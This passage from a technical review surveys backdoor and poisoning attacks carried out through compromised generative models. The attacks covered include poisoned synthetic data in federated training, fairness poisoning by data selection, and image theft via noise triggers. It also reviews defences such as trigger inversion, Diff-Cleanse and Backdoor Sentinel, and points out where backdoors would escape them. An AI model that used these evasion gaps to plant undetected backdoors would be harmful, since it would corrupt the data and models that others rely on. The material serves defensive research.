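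A server in federated training often has no data of its own, so one design gives it a pretrained generative model. The server generates labelled pictures of the task's classes, trains a first classifier on them, and sends it to every client. The clients continue training on their private data and return their models. The server averages these models and then trains the average further on the synthetic pictures, using the clients' models as teachers. This step, called ensemble distillation, works even if the clients have different network designs, because the server compares their outputs, not their weights.

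*Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) tests what happens when an attacker compromises the generative model in this design. In its scenario, an outsider inserts instructions into the server's queries once and never takes part in the training. The image experiments used 10,000 pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. In every class except the target class, a fifth of the pictures carried a small patch and the target class's label. The paper does not explain how the patch got into DALL-E's pictures, so the experiments show how poisoned synthetic data affects a federated system, but not how easily an attacker could make a generator produce it.

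For CIFAR-10, this means 1,800 patched pictures, or 18 per cent of the synthetic set. They are labelled "aeroplane", the target class, along with 1,000 real pictures of aeroplanes, so 64 per cent of the pictures with that label show something else. Anyone who looked through a few dozen of them would notice. A generator whose pictures matched their labels, like the one in the Data-Chain Backdoor, would be harder to catch, but Li, Wu and Wang did not test one.

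These are the attack success rates when all clients used the same network design. The malicious-client column is for an ordinary backdoor attack, in which a compromised client sends an exaggerated update. "Many clients" means 100 clients for CIFAR-10, with 10 taking part in each round, and 20 for CIFAR-100, with 8 taking part. "Few clients" means 10 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100, all taking part in every round.

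| Setting | No attack | Malicious client | Poisoned synthetic data | Clean accuracy, no attack → poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, many clients, even | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% | 66.3 → 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, many clients, uneven | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% | 89.0 → 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, many clients, even | 0.5% | 7.3% | 89.6% | 31.0 → 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, many clients, uneven | 0.5% | 2.7% | 81.6% | 61.8 → 60.3% |
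| CIFAR-10, few clients, even | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% | 81.6 → 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, few clients, uneven | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% | 94.2 → 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100, few clients, even | 0.3% | 63.9% | 87.3% | 43.0 → 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, few clients, uneven | 0.4% | 19.6% | 83.4% | 61.2 → 60.9% |

(Accuracy is higher with uneven data because each client's test set has the same mix of classes as its training set, and a client with few classes has an easier task.)

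The malicious client's influence depends on how often the server selects it, so its attack almost disappears in a large system, whereas the poisoned synthetic data reaches every client. Success rates were similar, between 85 and 96 per cent, when the clients had different network designs. In a test on news articles, which used text from GPT-4 instead of pictures, success rates were between 71 and 79 per cent.

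### Why later rounds do not wash it out

The clients train on clean data, which should gradually erase the backdoor. Distillation restores it. For a synthetic picture x with label y, the server minimises

L = α·CE(G(x), y) + (1−α)·τ²·KL(G(x)/τ, ḡ(x)/τ)

Here G is the server's model and ḡ is the average output of the clients' models. CE measures the error against the label, and KL measures the disagreement with the clients. The temperature τ, which softens the outputs, was 1, and α was 0.2.

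For a patched picture, both terms of the loss push the server's model towards the attacker's target class. The picture is labelled as that class, and the clients also predict it because they started from a backdoored model. If the clients' average probability for the target class is p, the loss is lowest when the server's model gives that class a probability of 0.2 + 0.8p, with KL taken in its usual direction. For example, a p of 0.5 becomes 0.6. If clients forgot nothing between rounds, each complete distillation would move the probability a fifth of the way from its current value to 1.

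Li, Wu and Wang tested poisoning each of the two stages separately on CIFAR-10, with data spread evenly across ten clients. When they poisoned only the data for the first classifier, the attack worked at first, but its success rate fell to about 10 per cent by the end of training. When they poisoned only the distillation data, the attack took 40 rounds to match the full attack, which stayed above 80 per cent throughout. Distilling on pictures from a second, independent generator should therefore remove most of a backdoor planted at the start.

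Raising α gives more weight to the false labels, so by this explanation it should help the attacker, but the success rate fell from about 85 to 65 per cent when α went above 0.6. The paper does not explain why. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data, exceeding 80 per cent success only when more than a tenth of the pictures in each non-target class carried the patch.

### Nobody stands out

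Most robust aggregation rules look for clients that differ from the rest. If a shared flaw adds the same vector b to every client's update, the distances that Multi-Krum relies on do not change:

(Δ_i + b) − (Δ_j + b) = Δ_i − Δ_j

In this attack the clients are honest, and the backdoor is in the model they all start from. Discarding some of the clients therefore removes good data without removing the backdoor.

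With SignGuard, the attack still succeeded 81 to 96 per cent of the time across the eight settings in the table. With Krum, which keeps only the most typical update, it succeeded 79 to 96 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy dropped by 44 points in one setting. Limiting the length of updates worked better in some settings, with the success rate falling as low as 46 per cent. After training ends, pruning removes the neurons that respond least to the clients' clean data. It was the most consistent defence, but the attack still succeeded at least 63 per cent of the time.

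Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, examine the global model instead of the clients. They start from the observation that triggered pictures tend to cause unusually large values inside a backdoored network. Their defence puts a ceiling z on those values in four layers, choosing the ceilings to minimise

Σ (Ḡ(x; z) − G(x))² + λ·Σ‖z‖

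The first sum, over the synthetic pictures, keeps the capped model Ḡ close to the original G, and the second lowers the ceilings. The server increases λ while accuracy on the synthetic pictures stays acceptable and reduces it when accuracy falls too far. The server needs no real images or correct labels.

The defence cut the success rate of the compromised-generator attack from 82–96 per cent to 2–23 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. It was less effective against backdoors from malicious clients, which still had success rates of 22–41 per cent. Bi and Li tested the compromised generator only with a patch and false labels. The first sum also rewards the capped model for keeping its answers on any poisoned pictures in the synthetic set, so a trigger that works without unusually large values could survive.

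Their comparison with other defences needs some caution because the figures for seven of those defences are identical to those in the earlier paper by Li, Wu and Wang, although the two papers describe different numbers of clients for CIFAR-100.

### A partner that selects its data

Organisations can also share a generator directly. A hospital or bank, for example, might train a diffusion model on its private records and let a partner draw synthetic ones from it. *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the supplier could use this arrangement to make the partner's classifier unfair while keeping it accurate.

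They measure fairness by demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give a positive answer equally often for each group. For men and women, the gap is

|P(f(x) = 1 | man) − P(f(x) = 1 | woman)|

A classifier that judges 65 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women to be smiling has a gap of 0.30. Real groups can differ in how often they smile, so Luo and colleagues report how much larger the gap is than for a classifier trained on output from an untampered generator.

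The supplier does not edit anything. It chooses which genuine records to train on, so that the sensitive attribute S becomes a better clue to the label Y:

maximise I(S; Y), while keeping I(X, S; Y) within ξ of its original value

I is mutual information, which is zero when one variable reveals nothing about the other. X is the remaining features of a record. The constraint is meant to keep the data as useful for prediction as before, so that the partner's accuracy does not fall enough to raise suspicion.

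Suppose the supplier's photographs show smiling men, smiling women, unsmiling men and unsmiling women equally often. The supplier fills half of its training set with randomly chosen photographs and the other half with equal numbers of smiling men and unsmiling women. Men then make up 75 per cent of the smiling faces and 25 per cent of the unsmiling ones. A diffusion model reproduces such proportions to within about 5 percentage points in these experiments, and the partner's classifier learns that being male is evidence of a smile. Every training photograph is real and correctly labelled, and the generated faces can look normal because the fault is only in how often each combination occurs.

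Luo and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled for smiling and attractiveness, and on Adult, a table of personal records labelled for income above 50,000. The sensitive attribute was sex for the faces, and sex or race for the records. They trained the classifiers only on synthetic data. When the supplier selected half of the generator's training set, a standard diffusion model widened the gap by 0.33 for smiling and 0.30 for attractiveness. Accuracy on attractiveness fell by 2.6 per cent of its original value. Across both data sets and several poisoning rates, the loss of accuracy was generally below 5 per cent.

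Flipping labels, a cruder method, widened the gap for smiling by 0.45 but reduced accuracy on attractiveness by 19 per cent. Two GANs passed on less of the bias than the diffusion models, widening the gap for smiling by 0.17 and 0.24, because they copied the proportions of their training data less faithfully. The attack is therefore more effective with a better generator.

The partner can check the proportions. With a tool that recognises the attribute with an error rate of ε_d, the estimate r̂ from m generated images satisfies

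P(|r̂ − r| ≥ ε + ε_d) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

where r is the true share in the generator's output. For a tool that is 90 per cent accurate, 150 images keep the chance of an error of 0.2 or more below 10 per cent. That would usually be enough to tell 75 per cent from 50. In the experiments, 200 images typically gave errors below 0.1, and the pretrained model CLIP could often serve as the tool.

A skewed count does not prove an attack, since the supplier's customers or patients may really be distributed that way. The partner also has to guess which attribute to count. If its own test set records the sensitive attribute, it is simpler to measure the classifier's gap directly. A curious partner can also use the same counting method to learn private facts about the supplier's data, and Luo and colleagues present it mainly as a privacy attack.

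*Diffusion Federated Dataset* (Hahn and Lee, 2025) describes a more elaborate form of sharing, which draws one synthetic data set from a mixture of diffusion models that different parties have already trained on their own data. If ten models were mixed equally, one skewed model would account for a tenth of the distribution, which should weaken its effect but also make that effect harder to trace back to the model.

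### Using generated images to judge clients

Defenders also use generators. In *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026), the server makes a calibration set with Stable Diffusion 2 and runs every client's model on it. The set has 14,523 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a collection of 525 bird species. Many are deliberately stylised, for example with bold brushstrokes, and the researchers expect these to disrupt a manipulated model more than a clean one.

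A client's score is the average entropy of its model's predictions:

H = −Σ_k P_k·log P_k

where P_k is the probability the model gives to class k. Entropy is zero for complete certainty and highest when all classes seem equally likely. The server keeps the clients whose scores lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles and averages only their models.

The simulations had 30 clients, of which 20, 40 or 60 per cent were malicious. Alharbi and colleagues report that in the 40 per cent case on CIFAR-10, the server caught every malicious client but also rejected 17 per cent of the honest ones. They also report backdoor success rates up to 80 per cent lower than with other defences. Calibration on real photographs worked slightly better than on synthetic ones.

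The detection figures do not follow from the published rule. With 30 clients, the rule rejects those with the nine lowest and nine highest scores and keeps the other 12. If 12 clients are malicious and the server rejects them all, it must also reject six of the 18 honest ones, or 33 per cent. According to the paper, backdoored models tend to have higher entropy. If every malicious client scored higher than every honest one, the rule would catch only nine of the 12. The experiments may have used a somewhat different rule.

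Results were weaker when clients had very different data. Alharbi and colleagues report in an appendix that a backdoor attack called A3FL succeeded up to about 40 per cent of the time when 40 per cent of clients were malicious, and up to about 60 per cent of the time when 60 per cent were.

The method assumes that the calibration set is clean, and the published experiments do not include a tainted one. The effect would depend on how the set was tainted. Wrong labels would do little harm, because the score uses labels only to balance the classes. Poor or odd pictures that raised every client's entropy by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

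A trigger in the calibration pictures could matter more. If it matched the backdoor of some malicious clients, their models would classify those pictures with unusually high confidence, and their scores would fall. A small fall might hide these clients by bringing their high scores down to the level of honest clients' scores, but a large one would expose them by putting them at the bottom of the ranking. The worst case is a server that uses the same poisoned generator to start the clients' models and to check them. All the models would then react to the trigger in the same way, so the check would find nothing unusual.

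An independent source of calibration images would avoid that overlap. *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) removes the outside supplier by having the server train a GAN from the global model and test client updates on the GAN's images. This avoids the risk of downloading a poisoned generator, but if the global model already has a backdoor, images from a GAN that learns only from that model are a poor independent check.

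### Stealing images through federated training

The clients may also be training a diffusion model together, and the attacker may want their private images. *DataStealing*, a 2024 conference paper by Gan, Miao and Yang, considers a case where security rules prevent anyone from copying those images out of a client's system. The attacker corrupts the training on that client's system so that the shared model learns to turn particular noise triggers into particular private images. Once the finished model is public, the attacker adds the triggers to its starting noise and collects the images it generates.

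Each trigger is a pair of points chosen from a list of positions, so a list of 100 positions would give 4,950 triggers, enough to store thousands of images. To get past defences that measure the distance between updates, the attack trains only the most important parameters and adjusts the size of its update. Gan and colleagues report that the attack reproduced the targets more accurately than rival attacks, which either were detected or ruined the model.

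Here the attacker draws the starting noise, so they can use a noise trigger. A classifier trained on output the model generates from ordinary noise should be unaffected, since that noise does not contain the triggers.

Other attacks need no trigger. *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (2024), later published as *GIDM*, reconstructs training images from the gradients that clients send. *GIDM* shows a recovered 128-by-128-pixel image that is almost identical to the original, although Gan and colleagues describe such leaks as small and of low quality.

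## Can tampering be found by inspecting the generator?

Anyone who downloads a diffusion model has its weights and can run it as often as they like, so they can test it before using its images. Since 2023, researchers have published tests that detect backdoors activated by a special noise pattern or prompt. Most of these tests depend on how the model behaves when the trigger is present. A generator that taints training data has to produce tainted images in ordinary use, without a trigger, so these tests may miss it.

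### Searching for a noise trigger

Trigger inversion exploits the fact that a backdoored network's noise estimate can contain part of its trigger. A network trained with BadDiffusion returns ε + k_t·r when its input contains the trigger r, and k_t is about one half at the noisiest steps. Elijah, a defence from 2023, looks for this at step T, where generation starts. It adds a candidate pattern r to the noise and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

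E ‖ε_θ(r + ε, T) − 0.5·r‖²

An accurate clean network treats almost everything at step T as noise, so it returns roughly r + ε, the pattern plus the noise. The loss then grows with the size of r, so the search shrinks r towards zero. With a BadDiffusion backdoor, the true trigger cancels and leaves only the noise term, so the search can settle on it. An all-zero pattern gives an equally low loss, which is one reason the search can miss the trigger.

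Elijah's other weakness is its fixed value of 0.5. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a compromise between BadDiffusion, for which it gives a value of 1, and TrojDiff, for which the value is 0 because that attack leaves the training target unchanged. But *TERD*'s own formula for BadDiffusion gives 0.5 on the standard schedule, so Elijah's value suits that attack and is not a compromise, though it does not suit the others. VillanDiffusion's correction for deterministic samplers is about 1 at step T, and a clean network responds in the same way, so Elijah has almost no signal to detect there.

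*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this explanation. In its BadDiffusion test on CIFAR-10, Elijah classified every model correctly, and the triggers it recovered worked 56 per cent of the time. On models that VillanDiffusion had attacked for use with fast deterministic samplers, Elijah's accuracy was 62 per cent and its triggers worked 9 per cent of the time.

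TERD avoids having to know k_t. It feeds the network two inputs that contain the same candidate trigger but different noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and minimises

‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε₁), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂), t) − ε₂]‖ − λ·‖r‖

Each bracket is the network's error in estimating the noise. With the true trigger, both errors equal k_t·r, so they cancel for any value of k_t. The last term rewards larger patterns, which keeps the search away from zero.

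The noisy input should also contain a little of the attacker's picture, which the defender has never seen. Mo and colleagues therefore start near step T, where the picture has little effect, and substitute random noise for it. They then use the candidate trigger to generate the picture in ten steps and repeat the search using that picture. The whole search took 11 to 24 minutes on one data-centre processor, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models from scratch.

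### PureDiffusion step by step

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, kept Elijah's objective but applied it to several denoising steps, using a separate k_t for each. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* presents the enlarged version of 2025, which works like this:

1. The defender works out k_t. Anyone who has the noise schedule can calculate it from the formulas of the known attacks. Otherwise the defender plants a second backdoor in a copy of the model, with a trigger r′ of their own, and measures how much of r′ appears in each noise estimate: k_t = (ε_θ·r′)/‖r′‖². This value carries over to the unknown trigger because k_t does not depend on the pattern, although it does depend on the type of attack.
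2. The defender adds a random pattern r to fresh noise and runs the sampler to a randomly chosen step among the first 50.
3. Gradient descent changes r to reduce ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − k_t·r‖². The gradient passes back through every denoising step run so far, which is why the search stops at 50.
4. After 30 rounds, the defender switches to a loss much like TERD's and refines the pattern for another 500.
5. The defender generates pictures with and without the finished pattern and decides whether the model has a backdoor.

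The search took about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The paper also proposes the method for defenders without access to the weights, but it is hard to see how they would carry out step 3, because the gradient has to pass through the network.

The loss in step 3 is better at finding a trigger that works, while the loss in step 4 is better at finding the trigger the attacker used. With only the step 3 loss, the recovered trigger produced the attacker's picture 92.8 per cent of the time and was 29.8 units from the original. With only the step 4 loss, the figures were 72.9 per cent and 19.3 units, and with both losses they were 93.1 per cent and 18.3 units.

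A recovered trigger can look wrong and still work. In Truong and Le's 2024 tests on ten pairs of triggers and target pictures, one original trigger succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time and its recovered version 100 per cent. All their success rates are multiples of a sixteenth, so each was probably measured on 16 images. A defender should judge a recovered pattern by the pictures it produces.

In step 5, either of two signs is enough to condemn the model. One is that pictures made with the pattern are unusually alike: the average difference between pictures from ordinary noise is at least five times as large. The other, taken from TERD, is that the pattern shifts the noise too far from a standard Gaussian. For a coordinate with shift r_i and unchanged spread, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is

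r_i²/2

A bright square with r_i = 1 scores 0.5 per coordinate. A pattern capped at 0.15, as in Truong and Le's TooBad attack of 2026, scores at most 0.011. TERD checks both the average of these values, which rises when a trigger covers the whole image, and their variance, which rises when the trigger is a small patch.

### How reliable are the searches?

Mo and colleagues report that TERD identified every clean and every backdoored model in their tests, which covered all three of the early noise-trigger attacks and images of up to 256 by 256 pixels. The 2025 version of PureDiffusion faced 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, and its test included Elijah and TERD. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method caught, first with the attackers' usual triggers and then with harder ones such as warning signs and a larger stop sign:

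| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89.1 → 25.0% | 96.2 → 11.7% | 100 → 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | 43.2 → 15.9% | 92.5 → 65.5% | 100 → 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 11.5 → 8.2% | 88.9 → 5.8% | 100 → 76.2% |

Elijah also flagged between 13 and 53 per cent of the clean models. TERD flagged at most 14 per cent and the new method at most 4 per cent.

TERD therefore did not detect perfectly once the pattern changed. The figures for Elijah call for more caution, because they vary widely and come from researchers who were promoting rival methods. In tests against TrojDiff, Mo and colleagues found that Elijah caught none of the backdoored models in one test and 60 per cent in another, while Jiang and colleagues reported 100 per cent accuracy when the target was a single picture. Part of the difference probably comes from the classifier that uses Elijah's measurements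 to decide whether a model is backdoored, since its performance depends on the models used to train it.

The two tests in step 5 of PureDiffusion have different weaknesses. When a backdoor had three target pictures instead of one, the similarity test caught only 52.5 per cent of the models, while the divergence test caught 97.1 per cent. When the attacker kept the trigger close to ordinary noise, the similarity test caught 96.5 per cent and the divergence test only 23.7 per cent. Combining the tests detected about 97 per cent or more in each case. No model in the experiment had both several targets and a trigger close to ordinary noise, a combination that would weaken both tests.

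Mo and colleagues expected that a trigger faint enough to escape detection would also spoil the model's ordinary images. When they scaled the trigger down until TERD began to fail, those images became visibly worse, because the network could no longer separate triggered noise from clean noise. TooBad weakens that conclusion, because its standard backdoors escaped inversion and kept good FID scores. But its success rate implies that these backdoors also put the attacker's picture into some ordinary output. If so, Mo and colleagues may still be right that a careful look would expose them.

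All these methods assume that a pattern in the starting noise triggers the backdoor. The Data-Chain Backdoor of Lu and colleagues has no such trigger, since its generator puts stripes on golf balls whatever the noise. A search can therefore correctly find no noise trigger, and the user may still end up with a poisoned data set.

TEMPO-Diffusion uses a noise trigger, but the usual searches check the wrong steps. In the version that Aiken and colleagues used to poison classifiers, the trigger is present from step 750 to step 250. Elijah examines step 1,000, the 2025 version of PureDiffusion covers roughly steps 1,000 to 950, and TERD uses the first and last ten steps. The network never saw the trigger at those steps during training, so there is little reason to expect its noise estimate to contain any of it. A defender could search other steps, but would have to guess which ones. They would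 also have to repeat the search for every class label, because Aiken and colleagues train the model to ignore the trigger in all classes except one.

### Outputs that are too alike

Diff-Cleanse does not look for the trigger in the noise estimate. It searches for a pattern that makes the finished pictures resemble each other, on the assumption that a triggered model keeps producing the same thing. An image encoder turns each of N pictures into a list of features z_i, and the search minimises

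1 − (1/N²)·Σ_ij cos(z_i, z_j)

The sum measures the average similarity between pictures. Clean models also have patterns that reduce variety, but these usually produce plain black images or meaningless noise. Jiang and colleagues therefore penalise pictures with extremely high or low entropy, a measure of the variety of their pixel values. With this penalty, detection accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, compared with 51 to 75 per cent without it.

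The method flags a model if at least half of the pictures made with the recovered pattern fall into one group of close matches, usually defined by a cosine similarity above 0.9. For TrojDiff backdoors that produce a whole class of pictures, such as horses, Jiang and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.75. The lower limit would work poorly on a generator that takes class labels, because producing only horses is normal when a user asks for horses.

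UFID, a 2024 method, needs only the finished images. It makes small random changes to an input, generates several pictures and measures how similar they are. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested it on text-to-image models in *Backdoor Sentinel*. UFID was 91.9 per cent accurate against VillanDiffusion, whose target fills the whole picture, but only 50.9 to 58.9 per cent accurate against EvilEdit and two versions of BadT2I. Wang and colleagues explain that these attacks usually change only part of the picture and leave the rest as varied as before.

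A diversity test could miss a successful attack on a training set, because the poisoned pictures can vary as much as clean ones. Striped golf balls, for example, can differ in position, lighting and background as much as plain ones. Aiken and colleagues train their generator on many target pictures, with the coloured square in one, four or nine possible places. With the standard sampler and ordinary noise, at most 28.5 per cent of the pictures in the requested class carried the square, so they would fall short of Diff-Cleanse's limit of one half even if they were identical. A diversity test is still worth running, because it can expose a crude backdoor that keeps repeating one picture.

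### Unusual starting noise

Input tests examine the noise before it enters the model. DisDet, also from 2024, measures the divergence between the starting noise and a standard Gaussian, according to Aiken and colleagues. They also describe SpecDet, a newer test that uses a Fourier transform to look for faint local patterns. TERD also tests inputs. After recovering a trigger, it compares a noise sample's probability with and without the trigger and rejects the sample if the trigger makes it more probable.

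Mo and colleagues report that this comparison made no mistakes on the early attacks, but it cannot be perfect for very faint triggers. The strongest pattern that TooBad allows shifts the noise by 3.7 standard deviations in total, so the best threshold between clean and triggered noise is 1.85 standard deviations from the centre of each. Even a defender who knew the exact trigger would misclassify about 3 per cent of the samples in each group.

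These tests suit a service that accepts starting noise from strangers. They cannot detect the Data-Chain Backdoor or TEMPO-Diffusion, which work from the victim's own clean noise. They may be somewhat useful in pipelines that begin with photographs from the web, but they would need a different standard of what is normal because a photograph is not Gaussian noise.

### Jumps between noise predictions

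Backdoor Sentinel, the February 2026 defence by Wang and colleagues, watches the network while it generates. In an ordinary run, the noise estimate at one step is close to the estimate at the next. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger in the prompt disturbs this, as the backdoor pulls the picture towards the attacker's target. For a prompt c, they measure the mean squared difference between neighbouring estimates:

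TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. To learn what is normal, the defender runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this value at each step. A later prompt counts as triggered if its value exceeds

τ_t = μ_t + k_t·σ_t

at any step in the noisier part of the run, from step 50 down to step 20 in the main experiments. Here k_t is a safety margin, unrelated to the k_t of trigger inversion. It ranges from 2.5 where the values vary most to 6 where they vary least.

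The margin has to be wide because the test has about 30 chances to raise a false alarm. If the values were Gaussian and independent from step to step, a margin of 2.5 at every step would flag about 17 per cent of clean prompts.

The test does not need the model's weights. Wang and colleagues designed it for an outside auditor who receives logs of the noise estimates from a company, but anyone who runs the model at home can record them. The table gives its accuracy beside that of NaviT2I, an earlier method that examines the network's internal activity at the first step:

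| Attack | NaviT2I, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TNC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TNC, Stable Diffusion XL | TNC, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 91.4% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 74.5% | 91.2% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| EvilEdit | 63.4% | 74.4% | 66.4% | Not tested |
| Backdoor added by personalisation | 52.7% | 74.9% | 67.7% | Not tested |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.9% | 96.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

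Personalisation teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average accuracy was 86.1 per cent, 11 points above NaviT2I. For the two hardest attacks, however, one answer in four was wrong, rising to one in three for the same attacks on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow model, so Wang and colleagues compared successive noisy images instead of noise estimates.

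The baseline must use the same guidance weight as the run under test. Accuracy fell sharply when the weights differed, because guidance changes the size of the noise estimates. Wang and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the test and trains the model to keep neighbouring estimates close together. This made detection worse, but it also degraded the model's images, with and without the trigger.

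The 500 clean prompts are a problem when the generator is used to make a training set. A prompt counts as clean if it contains no trigger, and "a photo of a golf ball" contains none. If the suspect generator draws stripes on every golf ball, the striped pictures become part of the baseline. Leaving golf balls out of the baseline might not help, because the network has learned the stripes as a normal feature of the class and nothing would make it change course partway through the run. TEMPO-Diffusion may be easier to catch, because its trigger window opens during the part of the run that the test covers. Wang and colleagues tested only backdoors with trigger prompts, so this remains a guess.

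The Data-Chain Backdoor might be easier to detect partway through sampling, when its trigger is more visible. A defender could examine the images implied by the noise estimates at those steps, class by class, for a pattern that fades by the end. None of the methods described here does this.

### Repairing a generator

A user who finds a backdoor can delete the model. Repair makes sense when the model is expensive to replace, and it usually combines removing or changing a small part of the network with some further training.

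Jiang and colleagues prune channels, the groups of weights that each produce one feature inside the network. They estimate how much channel i matters by

I_i = Σ_k |θ_ik · Σ_t ∂L_t/∂θ_ik|

where θ_ik are the channel's weights and L_t is the training loss at step t. A weight multiplied by its gradient approximates the change in loss if that weight became zero. The defender calculates the score once with clean inputs and once with the recovered trigger, and removes the channels that matter much more for the trigger. Removing 1 to 2 per cent of them was enough to disable the backdoors almost completely, even when the recovered trigger was a poor one. An older pruning method that ignores the trigger had to remove 5 to 13 per cent.

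After pruning and fine-tuning, FID was 2.8 to 4.1 points higher than before, compared with 4.4 to 8.5 points for the older method. Since good CIFAR-10 models can score below 5, even the smaller rise is a noticeable loss of quality.

The fine-tuning can also preserve tampering that appears in ordinary output. Jiang and colleagues train the pruned network on 3,000 to 6,000 images that the suspect model generated from ordinary noise, and they also train it to match the original network's noise estimates. This is convenient when ordinary output is clean, but if the model puts stripes on its golf balls, both parts of the training teach the repaired network to keep doing so. Real photographs would be safer, but the noise-matching part of the loss would still have to be removed.

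Wang and colleagues start their repair from a single prompt that the detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer versions of it, leaving the original words in place so that the unknown trigger survives. For each version, a second diffusion model supplies a reference picture and the suspect model supplies a poisoned one. The repair then minimises

‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1·cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

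The first term teaches the network to denoise the reference picture correctly under the triggered prompt. The second pushes its estimates for the reference and poisoned pictures apart. Training covers only the part of the run where the detector found jumps, which is the first 20 per cent for BadT2I and the first 60 per cent for the others. It takes about three minutes. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

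| Attack | Attack success rate | FID with clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100 → 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100 → 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8 → 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| Backdoor added by personalisation | 92.9 → 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |

Average FID hardly changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, because one model that the attack had badly damaged improved by almost 20 points while the other three worsened by 4 to 8. Limiting the training to the suspicious steps helped. For the longer BadT2I trigger, training on every step needed 200 updates instead of 50 to reach a success rate of 0.3 per cent, and raised FID to 50.6.

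This method could in principle correct a tainted class, because it uses reference pictures from a different model. But the user would first have to know which class to correct, and the detector is unlikely to identify it. They would also need a second generator that produces that class correctly, and could then take their training images from that generator instead.

| Method | Access needed | Attacks tested | Blind spot when the aim is to taint a data set |
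|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah (2023) | Weights | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | Examines only the first denoising step; needs a noise trigger |
| TERD (2024) | Weights and noise schedule | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | Harder or faint triggers; image triggers learned as part of a class |
| PureDiffusion (2024) | Weights | BadDiffusion | Needs a noise trigger that acts in the first ten steps |
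| PureDiffusion (2025) | Weights; the schedule helps | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | Image triggers learned as part of a class; noise triggers that act later than the first 50 steps |
| Diff-Cleanse (2024) | Weights | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | Varied poisoned pictures; repair relies on the model's own output |
| UFID (2024) | Finished images | BadT2I, EvilEdit, VillanDiffusion, personalisation | Small marks in otherwise varied pictures |
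| DisDet (2024) | Starting noise | Noise triggers in models without prompts | Any attack that works from ordinary noise |
| Backdoor Sentinel (2026) | Noise estimates and 500 clean prompts; repair also needs the weights and a second model | BadT2I, EvilEdit, VillanDiffusion, personalisation | Ordinary prompts that already produce poisoned pictures |

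## What can checks on synthetic data and on the trained model catch?

A user who finds nothing wrong with a generator can still check the images it produces and the classifier trained on them. These checks are good at catching obvious faults, such as images of the wrong subject or a large fall in accuracy. A faint trigger on correctly labelled images is much harder to catch, and it barely changes FID, the usual score for image quality.

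### Why FID barely moves

Suppose an attacker marks a share π of the generated images, and the mark shifts their features by a vector d. The average of all the features then moves by only π·d. If the generator was otherwise perfect, the part of FID that compares averages rises from zero to

π²·‖d‖²

If one class in ten carries the mark, the difference in means adds 1 per cent of the squared shift, ‖d‖², to FID. The marked images also widen the spread of the features, which raises the part of FID that compares covariances. This adds about 0.2 per cent of ‖d‖² when the shift is as large as the ordinary spread in its direction. However large the shift, the two parts together cannot exceed π·‖d‖², where π is the share of images that are marked. Here that limit is 10 per cent of ‖d‖².

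A real generator already has some average error m, so the first part of FID becomes

‖m + π·d‖² = ‖m‖² + 2π·(m·d) + π²·‖d‖²

The middle term can be negative, in which case poisoning can improve the score. In the TEMPO-Diffusion experiments, Aiken and colleagues compared each backdoored model's FID with that of a clean one, using two samplers. The backdoored model scored better in 11 of 18 comparisons, and the changes in FID ranged from −1.79 to +3.16.

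FID also varies for reasons unrelated to the trigger. When Pan and colleagues scored poisoned and clean generators on prompts for classes other than the target, the scores still differed by up to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on Caltech15. Lu and colleagues scored their 200-class ImageNet generator on 5,000 images, of which only about 25 would have come from the poisoned class. FID rose from 14.99 to 15.89 with the striped trigger, but those 25 images are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

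### Comparing one class at a time

Scoring each class separately removes the dilution. If every picture in a class carries the mark, that class's score includes the full squared shift, which is 100 times what the mean term would include if a ten-class set were scored as a whole.

The drawback is that FID is too high in small samples. Even when two sets come from the same source, their measured averages differ by chance, which adds roughly

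Tr(Σ)·(1/n + 1/m)

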